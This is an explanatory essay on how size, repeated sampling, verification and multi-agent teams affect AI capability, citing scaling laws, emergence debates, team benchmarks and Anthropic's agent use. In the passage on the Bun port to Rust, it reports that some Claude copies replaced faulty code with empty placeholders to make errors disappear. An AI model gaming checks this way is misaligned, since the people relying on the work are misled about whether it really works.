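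A region could become a separate mind in one respect but not in others. Memories would differ first, since each region would learn things that hadn't yet reached the others. Shared goals could last much longer if the designers fixed them in advance and each region checked its goals against a stored copy. By the criteria for linked brains, the result would resemble Shulman's superorganism, with one set of goals but no single stream of decisions.

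### What institutions do about delay

Human institutions already think more slowly than their members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. An employee can react quickly, but the company as a whole doesn't consider the theft. It decided months or years earlier to have staff in the shop and told them what to do. Empires worked similarly when letters took weeks to arrive. A Roman governor knew roughly what the emperor wanted and decided most things without asking him.

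Many other tasks can be done despite delays. Someone searching for a large prime number can give each region a different range of numbers and wait for one to find a prime. A reader of the LessWrong post objected more generally that a machine can wait as long as a message takes to arrive. There's no reason to assume it would get bored, and another reader suggested it could switch itself off for a few milliseconds.

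These replies show that a very large mind could achieve a great deal despite its delays. They defend its unity less well, because its regions can still change while they wait for messages. An institution works because its members can act sensibly without consulting one another, but the more often they do so, the more the institution resembles a group of minds. Delay is also much harder to tolerate when the situation changes faster than messages travel. Trading programs already have to run close to a stock exchange's computers, because prices may change before a signal arrives from further away.

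Sandberg (2018) describes a similar problem in governments, which he says are partly hybrids of people and computers with "internal speed gaps", where the slower parts have to supervise the faster ones. The gap could be much wider in a planet-sized mind. If one region of Zeus began to pursue the wrong goal, a message about it would reach the other side in 0.04 seconds, but by then the region would have had the equivalent of fifteen months to act.

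## A language model made larger

Planet-sized computers are hypothetical, but engineers routinely enlarge artificial neural networks and measure what changes. In 2024 Meta released eight text-only versions of its Llama 3 language model, ranging from about 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that set the strength of a network's connections, so they are its nearest equivalent to synapses.

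In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow treats the Llama family as a natural experiment in size, because Meta had little time to improve its methods between releases. The experiment is imperfect because Meta made the smallest models partly by cutting down a larger one. But it comes close to a test that nobody can run on a chimpanzee, enlarging the brain while keeping its design and the animal's upbringing nearly the same.

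### A scaling law with numbers in it

During training, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to that token. A lower loss means better prediction.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted a formula to the results, which researchers call a scaling law:

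L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. The first term never shrinks, because no model could predict every word a person will write.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the three terms are 1.69, 0.083 and 0.163, which add up to about 1.94. Such a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 14.4%. With a thousand times as many parameters and the same text, the second term falls to 0.008 and the typical probability rises to 15.5%. Even an infinitely large model would do little better, because the limited amount of text would still add 0.163 to its loss.

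Training the larger model on a thousand times as much text would raise the probability to 17.9%, close to the formula's limit of 18.5%. This would take a million times the computation, as in Wolfram's estimate for educating a brain a thousand times larger, and more text than anyone has collected. Other researchers refitted the formula in 2024 and put its first term at about 1.82, and nobody has tested it on a model with 70 trillion parameters. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than the general pattern, in which each multiplication of size brings a smooth but shrinking gain, and adding size without adding text soon stops helping.

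These gains look small partly because they are averages. Almost any model can guess the word after "once upon a", so larger models have little room to improve there. A large improvement on a few difficult tokens, such as the final figure in a long calculation, may barely change the average.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

As a language model grows, its predictions can improve smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly. Jason Wei and colleagues called such abilities "emergent" and described many apparent cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed near zero up to about 13 billion parameters and then rose sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding as further cases, and *Emergence*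 (2025) mentions a list of 137 claimed abilities.

A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an addition problem has a ten-digit answer, and each tenfold increase in a model's size raises its chance of getting any one digit right by ten percentage points. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten digits right is the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the tenth power.

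| Size of model (smallest = 1) | Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 34.9% |

Counting correct digits would show steady progress, while counting only perfect answers would show almost none for the first three models and then a rapid rise. A short test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, the smallest model would score zero about nine times in ten, even though it has a slight chance of getting each question right.

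Schaeffer and his colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported in one large collection of tests appeared under just two ways of scoring, both of which ignored partial success. When they rescored the answers of one family of models on three tasks, the signs of sudden change disappeared. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly enough.

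*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, disputes that the abilities "evaporate" and questions the rule Schaeffer's team used to decide which results counted as sudden. A more basic objection is that an all-or-nothing score is often the right one. A bank can't use a balance with nine correct digits out of ten, and a proof with one false step is invalid. If a task takes a long chain of steps, a small improvement at each step can take a model from almost always failing to often succeeding. That jump is real for anyone who needs the task done, even though it requires no new kind of thinking and researchers could have predicted it by measuring the individual steps.

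Some jumps may not come from scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes work by Du and colleagues, who found that certain abilities appeared once a model's loss fell below a threshold, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". They also found that models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss, provided they shared a design and a source of text. By Hoffmann's formula, a model with 35 billion parameters could match the loss of one with 70 billion by training on about 1.7 times as much text. On this evidence, an ability can appear suddenly as loss falls without depending on size in particular.

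Lu and colleagues, quoted in the same paper, attribute the supposed abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is a model's use of examples in the text it has just read. In-context learning improves with size, so this explanation of the jumps is consistent with larger models being able to do more.

The disagreement continues. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers call any ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained a model for it, even if it developed gradually. *Agentic Large Language Models*, one of the most recent surveys, describes the suddenness as contested. The choice of score explains many of the reported jumps, but nobody has shown that it explains all of them.

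### One large model or many attempts

Yudkowsky guessed that researchers with brains four times the usual size would do better than four times as many ordinary researchers. Language models allow a similar comparison, because running one takes about 2 × P × T operations, where P is its number of parameters and T is the number of tokens it processes. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses this rule to compare methods fairly. By the same rule, a model with 7 billion parameters can make ten attempts at a problem with the computation that a model with 70 billion needs for one attempt of the same length.

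If the smaller model has a chance q of solving the problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k. If q is 5%, the chance of at least one correct answer is 40% in ten attempts and 99.4% in a hundred.

Researchers call this chance coverage. Bradley Brown and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) by asking a model to fix bugs in real software. The model fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and produced at least one working fix for 56% with 250 attempts each. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) cites the work as evidence that repeated sampling increases coverage when the answers can be checked, as these fixes could be with test programs.

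In 2024, another team, led by Charlie Snell, compared giving a model more computation when it answers with making the model larger. On mathematical problems that the smaller model sometimes solved in a single attempt, the extra computation could help it outperform a model 14 times larger that used the same total computation. On the hardest problems, extra attempts and revisions brought little benefit, and the computation was better used to train a larger model. This fits the formula for coverage. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding an answer, ten attempts raise that chance to only about one in 100,000.

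More recent experiments show how quickly the gains can shrink. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes a system that samples several answers to hard geometry problems and uses a second model to help choose between them. The system scored 45.0% with two samples, 50.7% with four, 54.3% with eight and 56.5% with sixteen. Each further doubling added a little over 60% as much as the one before. If that continued, the score would level off near 60%.

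Computation at answering time can also go into longer reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models could find mistakes in difficult mathematical arguments, using a score that combines accuracy on correct and incorrect steps. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B reasoned for longer about each check, its score rose from 61.5 to 74.6. The smaller gpt-oss-20B went from 59.7 to 70.9. Having about six times as many parameters was therefore worth two to four points, while longer reasoning was worth eleven to thirteen. (Both models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the difference in their running costs is much less than sixfold.)

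In the same experiment, replacing one long check by gpt-oss-20B with up to sixteen quick ones barely improved on a single quick check. At least for this task, adding more lines of thought did not make up for less serial depth.

Working longer on an answer doesn't always improve it. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared repeated sampling with two methods in which a model criticises its own answer and tries again. For models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, repeated sampling did better with the same number of tokens, probably because these models were poor judges of their own work.

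### Why checking decides the result

A hundred attempts are of little use if nobody can tell which ones are right. Suppose again that 5% of a model's attempts are correct, and that a checker accepts all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it will accept about five correct answers and almost five wrong ones, so a user who picks an accepted answer at random will be right 51% of the time. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, the user will be right 84% of the time, and if it accepts 20%, 21% of the time. More attempts do not change these percentages, because they add correct and wrong answers in the same proportion.

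When there is no checker, an alternative is to choose the most common answer by voting, but this gives a wrong answer whenever a particular mistake is more common than the correct answer. Brown and his colleagues found that voting and trained scoring models stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Coverage kept rising, but these methods couldn't pick out the additional correct answers.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* examined cases where a model acting as a checker disagreed with the most common answer. On 150 school-level mathematics questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model disagreed 30 times and the 7-billion-parameter model only 8 times. In the disagreements where one side was right, the larger model was right only 20% of the time. Larger models therefore came closer to the results of voting mainly by agreeing with the vote more often. These numbers are small, and a model much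 larger than 7 billion parameters might do better. A checker trained for the job can also beat voting at about this size.

Training may matter more than size for a checker. In the geometry experiments, replacing checkers of 7 billion parameters with checkers of 32 billion raised the score by about four points, but the individual comparisons weren't statistically significant. Training them on data from the same kind of problem added 10 or 11 points at either size.

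Improving the model that writes the answers can make checking harder. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. Adding more models as judges can even make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the judges miss the same errors.

Repeated sampling is therefore most useful where a mechanical check rarely lets mistakes through, as with formal proofs that a computer can verify. Many attempts that each take little computation may then find a result that is new in practice. In philosophy or long-term policy, people disagree about what a good answer looks like, so extra attempts can't easily match the advantage of a larger or better-trained model.

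### Size and training method since 2024

The best language models of 2025 and 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023, but size alone does not account for the improvement. Each major version of OpenAI's GPT series up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much training computation as the one before. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, while doing better on many useful tasks.

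Companies train language models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, it learns to behave usefully, and since about September 2024 this has included practising long chains of reasoning on problems. Companies had typically used a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a company cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a company that spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gets the same performance that had taken $200 million and $2 million. The saving depends heavily on which test is used to measure performance, and the estimate leaves out the cost of the experiments needed to develop the methods.

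GPT-4.5 followed the older approach, using about ten times as much pre-training computation as GPT-4. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* finds that the model's scores were at least as good as would be predicted from the Llama 3 models, so greater scale was still producing the expected gains. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an analyst at Epoch AI who believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. A company could spend its money better by improving the training of a smaller model.

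Even these comparisons don't isolate size, because training computation also depends on how much text a model processes. A company can also use a large model to write training material for a small one, and it isn't obvious whether the large model's computation should count towards the small one's total.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training computation than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. The computation used for post-training had been growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total, and companies could then no longer increase it cheaply. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but companies seldom publish the computation or size of their leading models, so outsiders can't easily check the forecast. They also can't tell how much of Astra's ability came from a larger network and how much from better training.

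### The workspace inside a language model

A larger network can store more knowledge, but it may still be unable to consider more of it at once. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes a similar limit in people. According to the theory, many specialised brain processes run unconsciously in parallel, and only a small part of their results enters a shared workspace, where other processes can use it for reasoning and speech.

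Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each token in a model's vocabulary, they identified the pattern of internal activity that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They then gave the model unfinished sentences, including "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model during this sentence, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

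About 25 of these patterns were active at a time, and they accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at any point, with one or two in any layer. If the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 could be present, including animals the model hadn't read yet. The model seems to have represented the category rather than remembered 80 separate items. Six is close to the five or seven items Wolfram gives for human working memory, but the count depends on the threshold researchers set for counting a word as present.

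Whether this capacity grows with size is an open question. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the workspace scales, and suggest studying whether smaller models have a smaller workspace, a less reliable one or none. One hint from their results is that larger Claude models tended to be better at keeping a concept active on instruction while copying an unrelated sentence. Another is that swapping one hidden concept for another changed the answer as intended in 54% of trials on Haiku, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet and Opus. But these percentages measure how well the researchers could control the models, and are weak evidence of how many ideas the models could combine.

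Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, tested a related prediction on models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Information is supposed to enter the brain's workspace abruptly, so Rahbar measured how abruptly information became readable from one layer of a network to the next. He did not find sharper transitions in larger models. The study has a single author and includes no model close in size to the leading ones, so it is weak evidence about them.

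The method used on Claude is also biased toward patterns that grow stronger from layer to layer and stay consistent across different texts, as Ostrow (2026) shows in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. Ostrow takes no position on whether such patterns amount to a workspace. If a model reasons partly with patterns that lack these properties, its capacity could be larger than Gurnee's team measured.

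Making a model larger can also add serial depth, because a network with more layers can fit more successive steps between one token and the next. When one of the Claude models calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order at successively later layers. If a calculation needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Suppressing the workspace harmed Sonnet's mathematics much less when the model wrote out its steps. Text can therefore help a language model in some of the ways Deutsch expects paper to help a person, though this doesn't show that either can grasp a whole long argument at once.

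### What networks can tell us about brains

Scaling laws are the best available evidence of how size alone affects a learning system. They support Cannell's view that a larger network keeps getting better at predicting a complicated world, provided it has enough data to learn from. They also give reason to doubt that a brain a thousand times larger would be a thousand times better at any particular task.

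Applying the numbers to brains is much riskier. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by adolescence, while the 70-billion-parameter model in the worked example trained on 14,000 times as many tokens. Something about human brains, or about the rest of a child's experience, makes children learn far more efficiently, and brains may benefit from extra neurons differently than models benefit from extra parameters. Brains also send signals in loops, so they can hold a thought and develop it without putting it into words. A standard language model passes information through its layers in one direction, but it can retrieve its internal records of earlier text much more reliably than people can remember what they have just heard. When a model is made larger, its wiring and working memory need not grow the way a brain's would.

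The training text also limits the comparison. A model that predicted human writing perfectly would have the lowest possible loss, but that loss would not measure whether the model could have a thought that no human could follow. Training on problems with checkable answers lets a model go beyond what people have written, and the best results then depend on the quality of the problems and checks as well as the size of the network.

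## A data centre running many copies of one model

When a company sells access to a language model, it loads the same parameters onto many groups of chips, and each copy works on a different text. A data centre full of these copies is the closest existing thing to a cluster of brain-sized units. In repeated sampling, many copies attempt the same problem without communicating. More recently, companies have also made copies work in teams, where the copies divide up a job and send one another messages.

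One copy of a model can need much less hardware than a brain-sized unit. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and produces 100 tokens per second. At two operations per parameter, it needs 2 × 10¹³ operations per second, a fiftieth as many as a brain-sized unit. The New Carlisle data centre could in theory run 81 million copies of it. At a tenth of its theoretical peak, the data centre could run 8 million.

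### A country of geniuses

The best-known name for this arrangement is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", from the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In the passage quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, he expects that the hardware used to train a powerful model could later run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could do unrelated jobs or collaborate as people do.

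Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thought AI of this kind could be one or two years away, though it might take much longer. Fortune (2026) reports his warning that such a country might be the most serious threat to national security in a century.

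Fifty million human-like minds at 10¹⁵ operations per second each would need about 31 data centres like New Carlisle, or 310 if they ran ten times faster than people. Copies of a language model could need far less computing power. The number of minds is therefore the least doubtful part of Amodei's scenario. How able each one would be, and how much they would gain from one another, are harder to know.

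In his 2024 essay, Amodei argued that slow experiments, missing data and human institutions would limit how fast the copies could solve problems. He guessed that they might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times, however many copies there are.

### A company run by copies of its leader

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a more centralised arrangement in a 2025 essay about companies whose workers and managers are all AIs. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he complains that most people picture everyone having one very smart assistant and overlook what AIs could do as a group because they are digital. A company could copy them, merge them, or distil them, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

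Patel's main example is an AI version of Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. A human chief executive can't read every message in a large company, so news reaches the top through layers of managers, and each layer leaves something out. The AI version would have copies of itself throughout the company, all with the same judgement. They would report back to a central mind with vast computing power, which could work through many strategies before choosing one.

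By the criteria for linked brains, Patel's company would have one stream of decisions, while Amodei's country would have millions. The company resembles Shulman's superorganism but would remember much more, because Shulman's group deletes its temporary copies and keeps only their results, while Patel wants the centre to absorb what its copies learn.

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo had already asked when such a group should count as one mind. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of thinking. He thought developers were reasonably likely to train AGI in a setting with many agents, and that we would then need to judge the group's ability as well as each member's. He suggested that if the agents cooperate, it may be useful to think of them all as one AGI. He thought we should arguably see humanity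 in the same way when we compare it with chimpanzees.

Ngo thought such a collective might be more flexible and easier to interpret than a single large AGI, probably in part because people can read messages more easily than the activity inside a network. But it could be harder to correct by training, because if a thousand agents fail at a job together, somebody has to work out which of them to change. Later that year, *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) described duplication and cooperation as one route from AGI to superintelligence, along with AGIs learning from one another's culture and improving their own training.

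### What copies can do that colleagues can't

A new copy starts with everything the model learned in training, so a company can add a trained worker as soon as it has a free chip. Engineers can also duplicate a copy partway through a job, along with its internal record of everything it has read, so that a hundred copies start from the same half-finished analysis and each explore a different continuation. Kasparov's opponents could not duplicate their thinking in this way, and Yudkowsky thought this was one reason they lost.

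Combining the copies' results is harder. Two copies that have worked separately can't simply merge their internal records, so each normally writes a summary for the others to read. Like the economist and the physicist, each copy then has to know in advance which parts of its work are worth explaining.

Copies can pool what they learn during training. Each of K copies reads a different piece of text and calculates a small adjustment to every parameter that would improve its own predictions. The computers average these adjustments and apply the result to every copy:

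new parameters = old parameters − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)/K

Here g₁ is the first copy's calculation of how its loss changes with each parameter, and η (eta) sets the size of the step. After each step the copies are identical again, and all of them have learned a little from every text. If a thousand copies each read a different book, they become one model that has read all the books, without having to tell one another about them as people would. The model may retain only a little from a single reading, however.

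The parameters usually stay fixed during use. If one copy finds that a database gives wrong dates, the others won't have this information unless it leaves a note and they read it. The merging Patel describes is routine in training but not yet in most teams of working copies.

### Mistakes that every copy makes

Copies also share their misconceptions. Some of a language model's errors arise because it picks partly by chance among likely tokens, and another attempt may avoid them. Others come from something false or missing in what the model learned, and a thousand copies may all make them.

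Correlated errors limit how much averaging the estimates of many copies improves accuracy. If the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ (rho), averaging n copies' estimates of a quantity is as accurate as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) estimates with independent errors.

| Correlation between errors | Ten copies are worth | A thousand copies are worth | No number of copies is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
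| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.2, Amodei's 50 million geniuses would be no better at estimating something than five independent ones. The correlation must vary from question to question, so no single row describes a real model. The calculation also applies only when all the copies answer the same question, so it does not limit what they can do by working on different questions.

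To make its copies less likely to share mistakes, a company could give them different instructions or evidence, or mix in models from other companies. Different evidence helps when a mistake came from the material a copy was given, but not when it came from the parameters all the copies share. Models from other companies have separate parameters, but their developers train them on much of the same public text, so they may still make some of the same mistakes.

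### Testing teams on six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams. An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses a tool, such as a web browser, and chooses its next step based on the result. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They used the same prompts and tools for every arrangement and tried to give each team the same total computing budget as a single agent.

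The researchers organised the teams in four ways. In the simplest, agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. In another, the agents debated as equals. In a third, a leader divided the work and checked the results. The fourth also had a leader, but the workers could message each other. The table gives success rates averaged over the models.

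| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (leader) | About 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (debate) | About 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (debate) | About 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (separate) | 27.8% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (leader and messages) | 44.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (leader and messages) | 17.0% |

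Across all tasks and team types, using a team changed results by an average of −0.3%. The large gains in finance and the large losses in Minecraft, a video game about building, depended on how the work could be divided. When a team analysed a company, one agent could read its official filings while another looked at regulation and news and a third studied its operations. The leader could then combine what they found. A single agent had to do these things in turn and often ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough.

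A single agent made a stone wall in Minecraft in three steps. It looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team with a leader assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to craft the wall. Only the crafting needed its own agent, since looking up a recipe takes a moment and every agent could see the supplies. The team used much of its budget on messages about the task.

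Kim and colleagues conclude that using a team tends to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is little left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. They cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues in which the benefits of teams shrank as the models improved. The evidence for an exact threshold is weaker. The threshold term in their statistical model was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for having only six sets of tasks. The rule did fit about 15 of 16 further combinations of model and task, but each of those was tested on only 20 problems. Debating teams also slightly beat single agents on the office tasks, even though a single agent succeeded 63% of the time.

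### Where adding agents stopped helping

Part of the cost is that agents have to read and answer one another. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average to finish a task. A debating team took 26.1, a team with a leader 27.7, and a team with both a leader and messages between workers 44.3. The researchers fitted a formula for the number of turns T used by n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, going from five agents to ten triples the number of turns, from 51 to 157. If the total number of tokens is fixed, each turn then gets about a third as many. The team fitted the formula to groups of at most four, so ten is an extrapolation.

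They also ran a smaller test with up to nine agents. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weaker of two Google models, did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating teams did best with fewer agents, and teams with a leader gained little from having more than five.

These limits are partly due to the small token budget. Each trial used about 4,800 tokens of reasoning on average, roughly the length of a long magazine article, so every message between agents left noticeably fewer tokens for reasoning. A company that cares more about the result than the cost can give each new agent its own budget.

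The paper reports that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with a leader, but these figures are estimates, based on the transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Separate agents failed at 63% of tasks overall and single agents at 53%, so the failure rate for separate agents was only about 1.2 times as high.

Mixing models did not reliably help. Among 13 mixed teams doing web research, those with a leader scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed debating teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. These results suggest that avoiding shared mistakes helps little if it means adding weaker agents, although a mixture of equally strong models might do better.

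Strong workers also mattered more than a strong leader in all three companies' models. With Anthropic's models, a weak leader with strong workers succeeded on 42% of tasks, compared with 32% for a team made entirely of strong models. Patel wants to give the leader most of the computing power, so this result is slight evidence against his plan. But the leaders in the experiment mainly assigned searches and combined the answers, while the leader of a company has to decide which problems are worth working on.

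### Teams with larger budgets

Anthropic reported a much larger benefit from its own teams in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). In this system, a lead agent plans a search and creates several other agents to carry it out. With Claude Opus 4 as the leader and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the team beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on the company's internal test of research questions. One question asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American companies. The team divided up the companies, while the single agent searched for them one at a time and failed.

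The team also used more tokens. Anthropic says an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as one agent. On a public test of finding obscure information, the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the team's advantage may have come from using more tokens. Teams are a convenient way to do this because each agent can read only a limited amount of text, and a new agent starts with its full limit available.

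Even so, Anthropic found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. This fits Yudkowsky's view that it is better to use hardware for better minds than for more minds, though the result covers only one generation of models and one doubling.

In the early teams, some leaders created 50 agents to answer a simple question, and agents distracted one another with constant updates. When a leader asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage" without further detail, one agent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Clearer instructions reduced the wasted effort, which suggests that sharing parameters is not enough for copies to divide work well.

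Working in parallel cut the time needed to answer complicated questions by up to 90%. But the lead agent had to wait for the slowest agent in each group, and it could not redirect the others while it waited. Anthropic said in 2025 that most programming was poorly suited to teams of agents, because it divided less easily than research and because agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

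*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked at teams of agents that build web applications. Its title refers to a 1975 book by the engineer Fred Brooks, who warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose in larger teams. This measure can make larger teams look more efficient than they are, because eight agents sharing a job would each use an eighth of the tokens even if sharing it brought no benefit. The rise beyond eight is more informative, because it means coordination was adding work faster than the extra agents were dividing it.

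### Sixty-four copies rewrite a program

A year after Anthropic called programming a poor fit for teams, one programmer used dozens of copies of Claude to rewrite Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. He estimated that a small team of engineers would need a full year for the work, which Claude finished in 11 days using about 50 automated workflows.

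Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust. Claude wrote a guide from the discussion, and other copies of Claude worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Within about two minutes, the copies were undoing one another's work. One ran a command that set aside all the unsaved changes in the shared folder, another ran the command that restores them, and then one ran a command that erases them. Sumner banned such commands and divided the work among four separate folders, each with 16 copies. At its fastest, the group wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked yet.

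The first full check of the code found about 16,000 errors. Sixteen groups of four copies worked through them. In each group, one copy fixed an error, two looked for faults in the fix, and the fourth applied their suggestions. Some copies replaced faulty code with empty placeholders to make the errors disappear, so Sumner instructed the reviewers to reject suspicious workarounds. He spent most of the 11 days watching the output and correcting the process in this way.

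The reviewers saw only the changes to the code and were told to assume that the changes were wrong. They found serious bugs in code that looked plausible and had passed the automatic checks. So a copy can catch another copy's mistakes when it starts without the other's reasoning. It presumably can't catch a mistake that comes from a false belief they share.

Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks, did much to make up for this. They don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the copies could run them on the new code. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. By 14 May the new version passed the tests on all six combinations of operating system and chip that Bun supports.

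Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, provides some outside confirmation that the new version is in use. He searched an installed copy of Anthropic's programming assistant, found the names of 563 of the new Rust files, and concluded that the code appeared to be running on millions of devices. Tests and wide use do not prove that the port added no new bugs, but they are much stronger evidence that it works than the number of lines written.

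The port was unusually easy to divide and check, because the old program showed exactly what each new file should do and the tests showed whether it did. A team designing something new would have neither, so the gain in speed might be much smaller.

### Thirty thousand agents at one company

By August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal research and engineering platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is close to the 38,000 brain-sized units that would fill a room, but the population of Amodei's country is about 1,700 times larger. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or about 1,100 a day for each agent at work.

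Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains how Anthropic used a six-level scale from Epoch AI to measure Claude's contribution to its AI research and development. At the level called "leads", an AI does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from about 1% or less in February and March. It either led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it with complete independence. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic published the figures partly because the world was considering whether to slow AI development.

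Anthropic measured all this itself from internal records such as workplace messages. The share of work that involves AI also doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the speedup. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI instead halved the time for 90% of the work, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. The real figure could be higher or lower, but tens of thousands of agents don't make research tens of thousands of times faster while people still have to do or approve part of it.

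Human attention is already scarce. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company has described a possible future in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while still deciding its direction. Even at the lower figure, those 100 people could do at most 1% of the work themselves.

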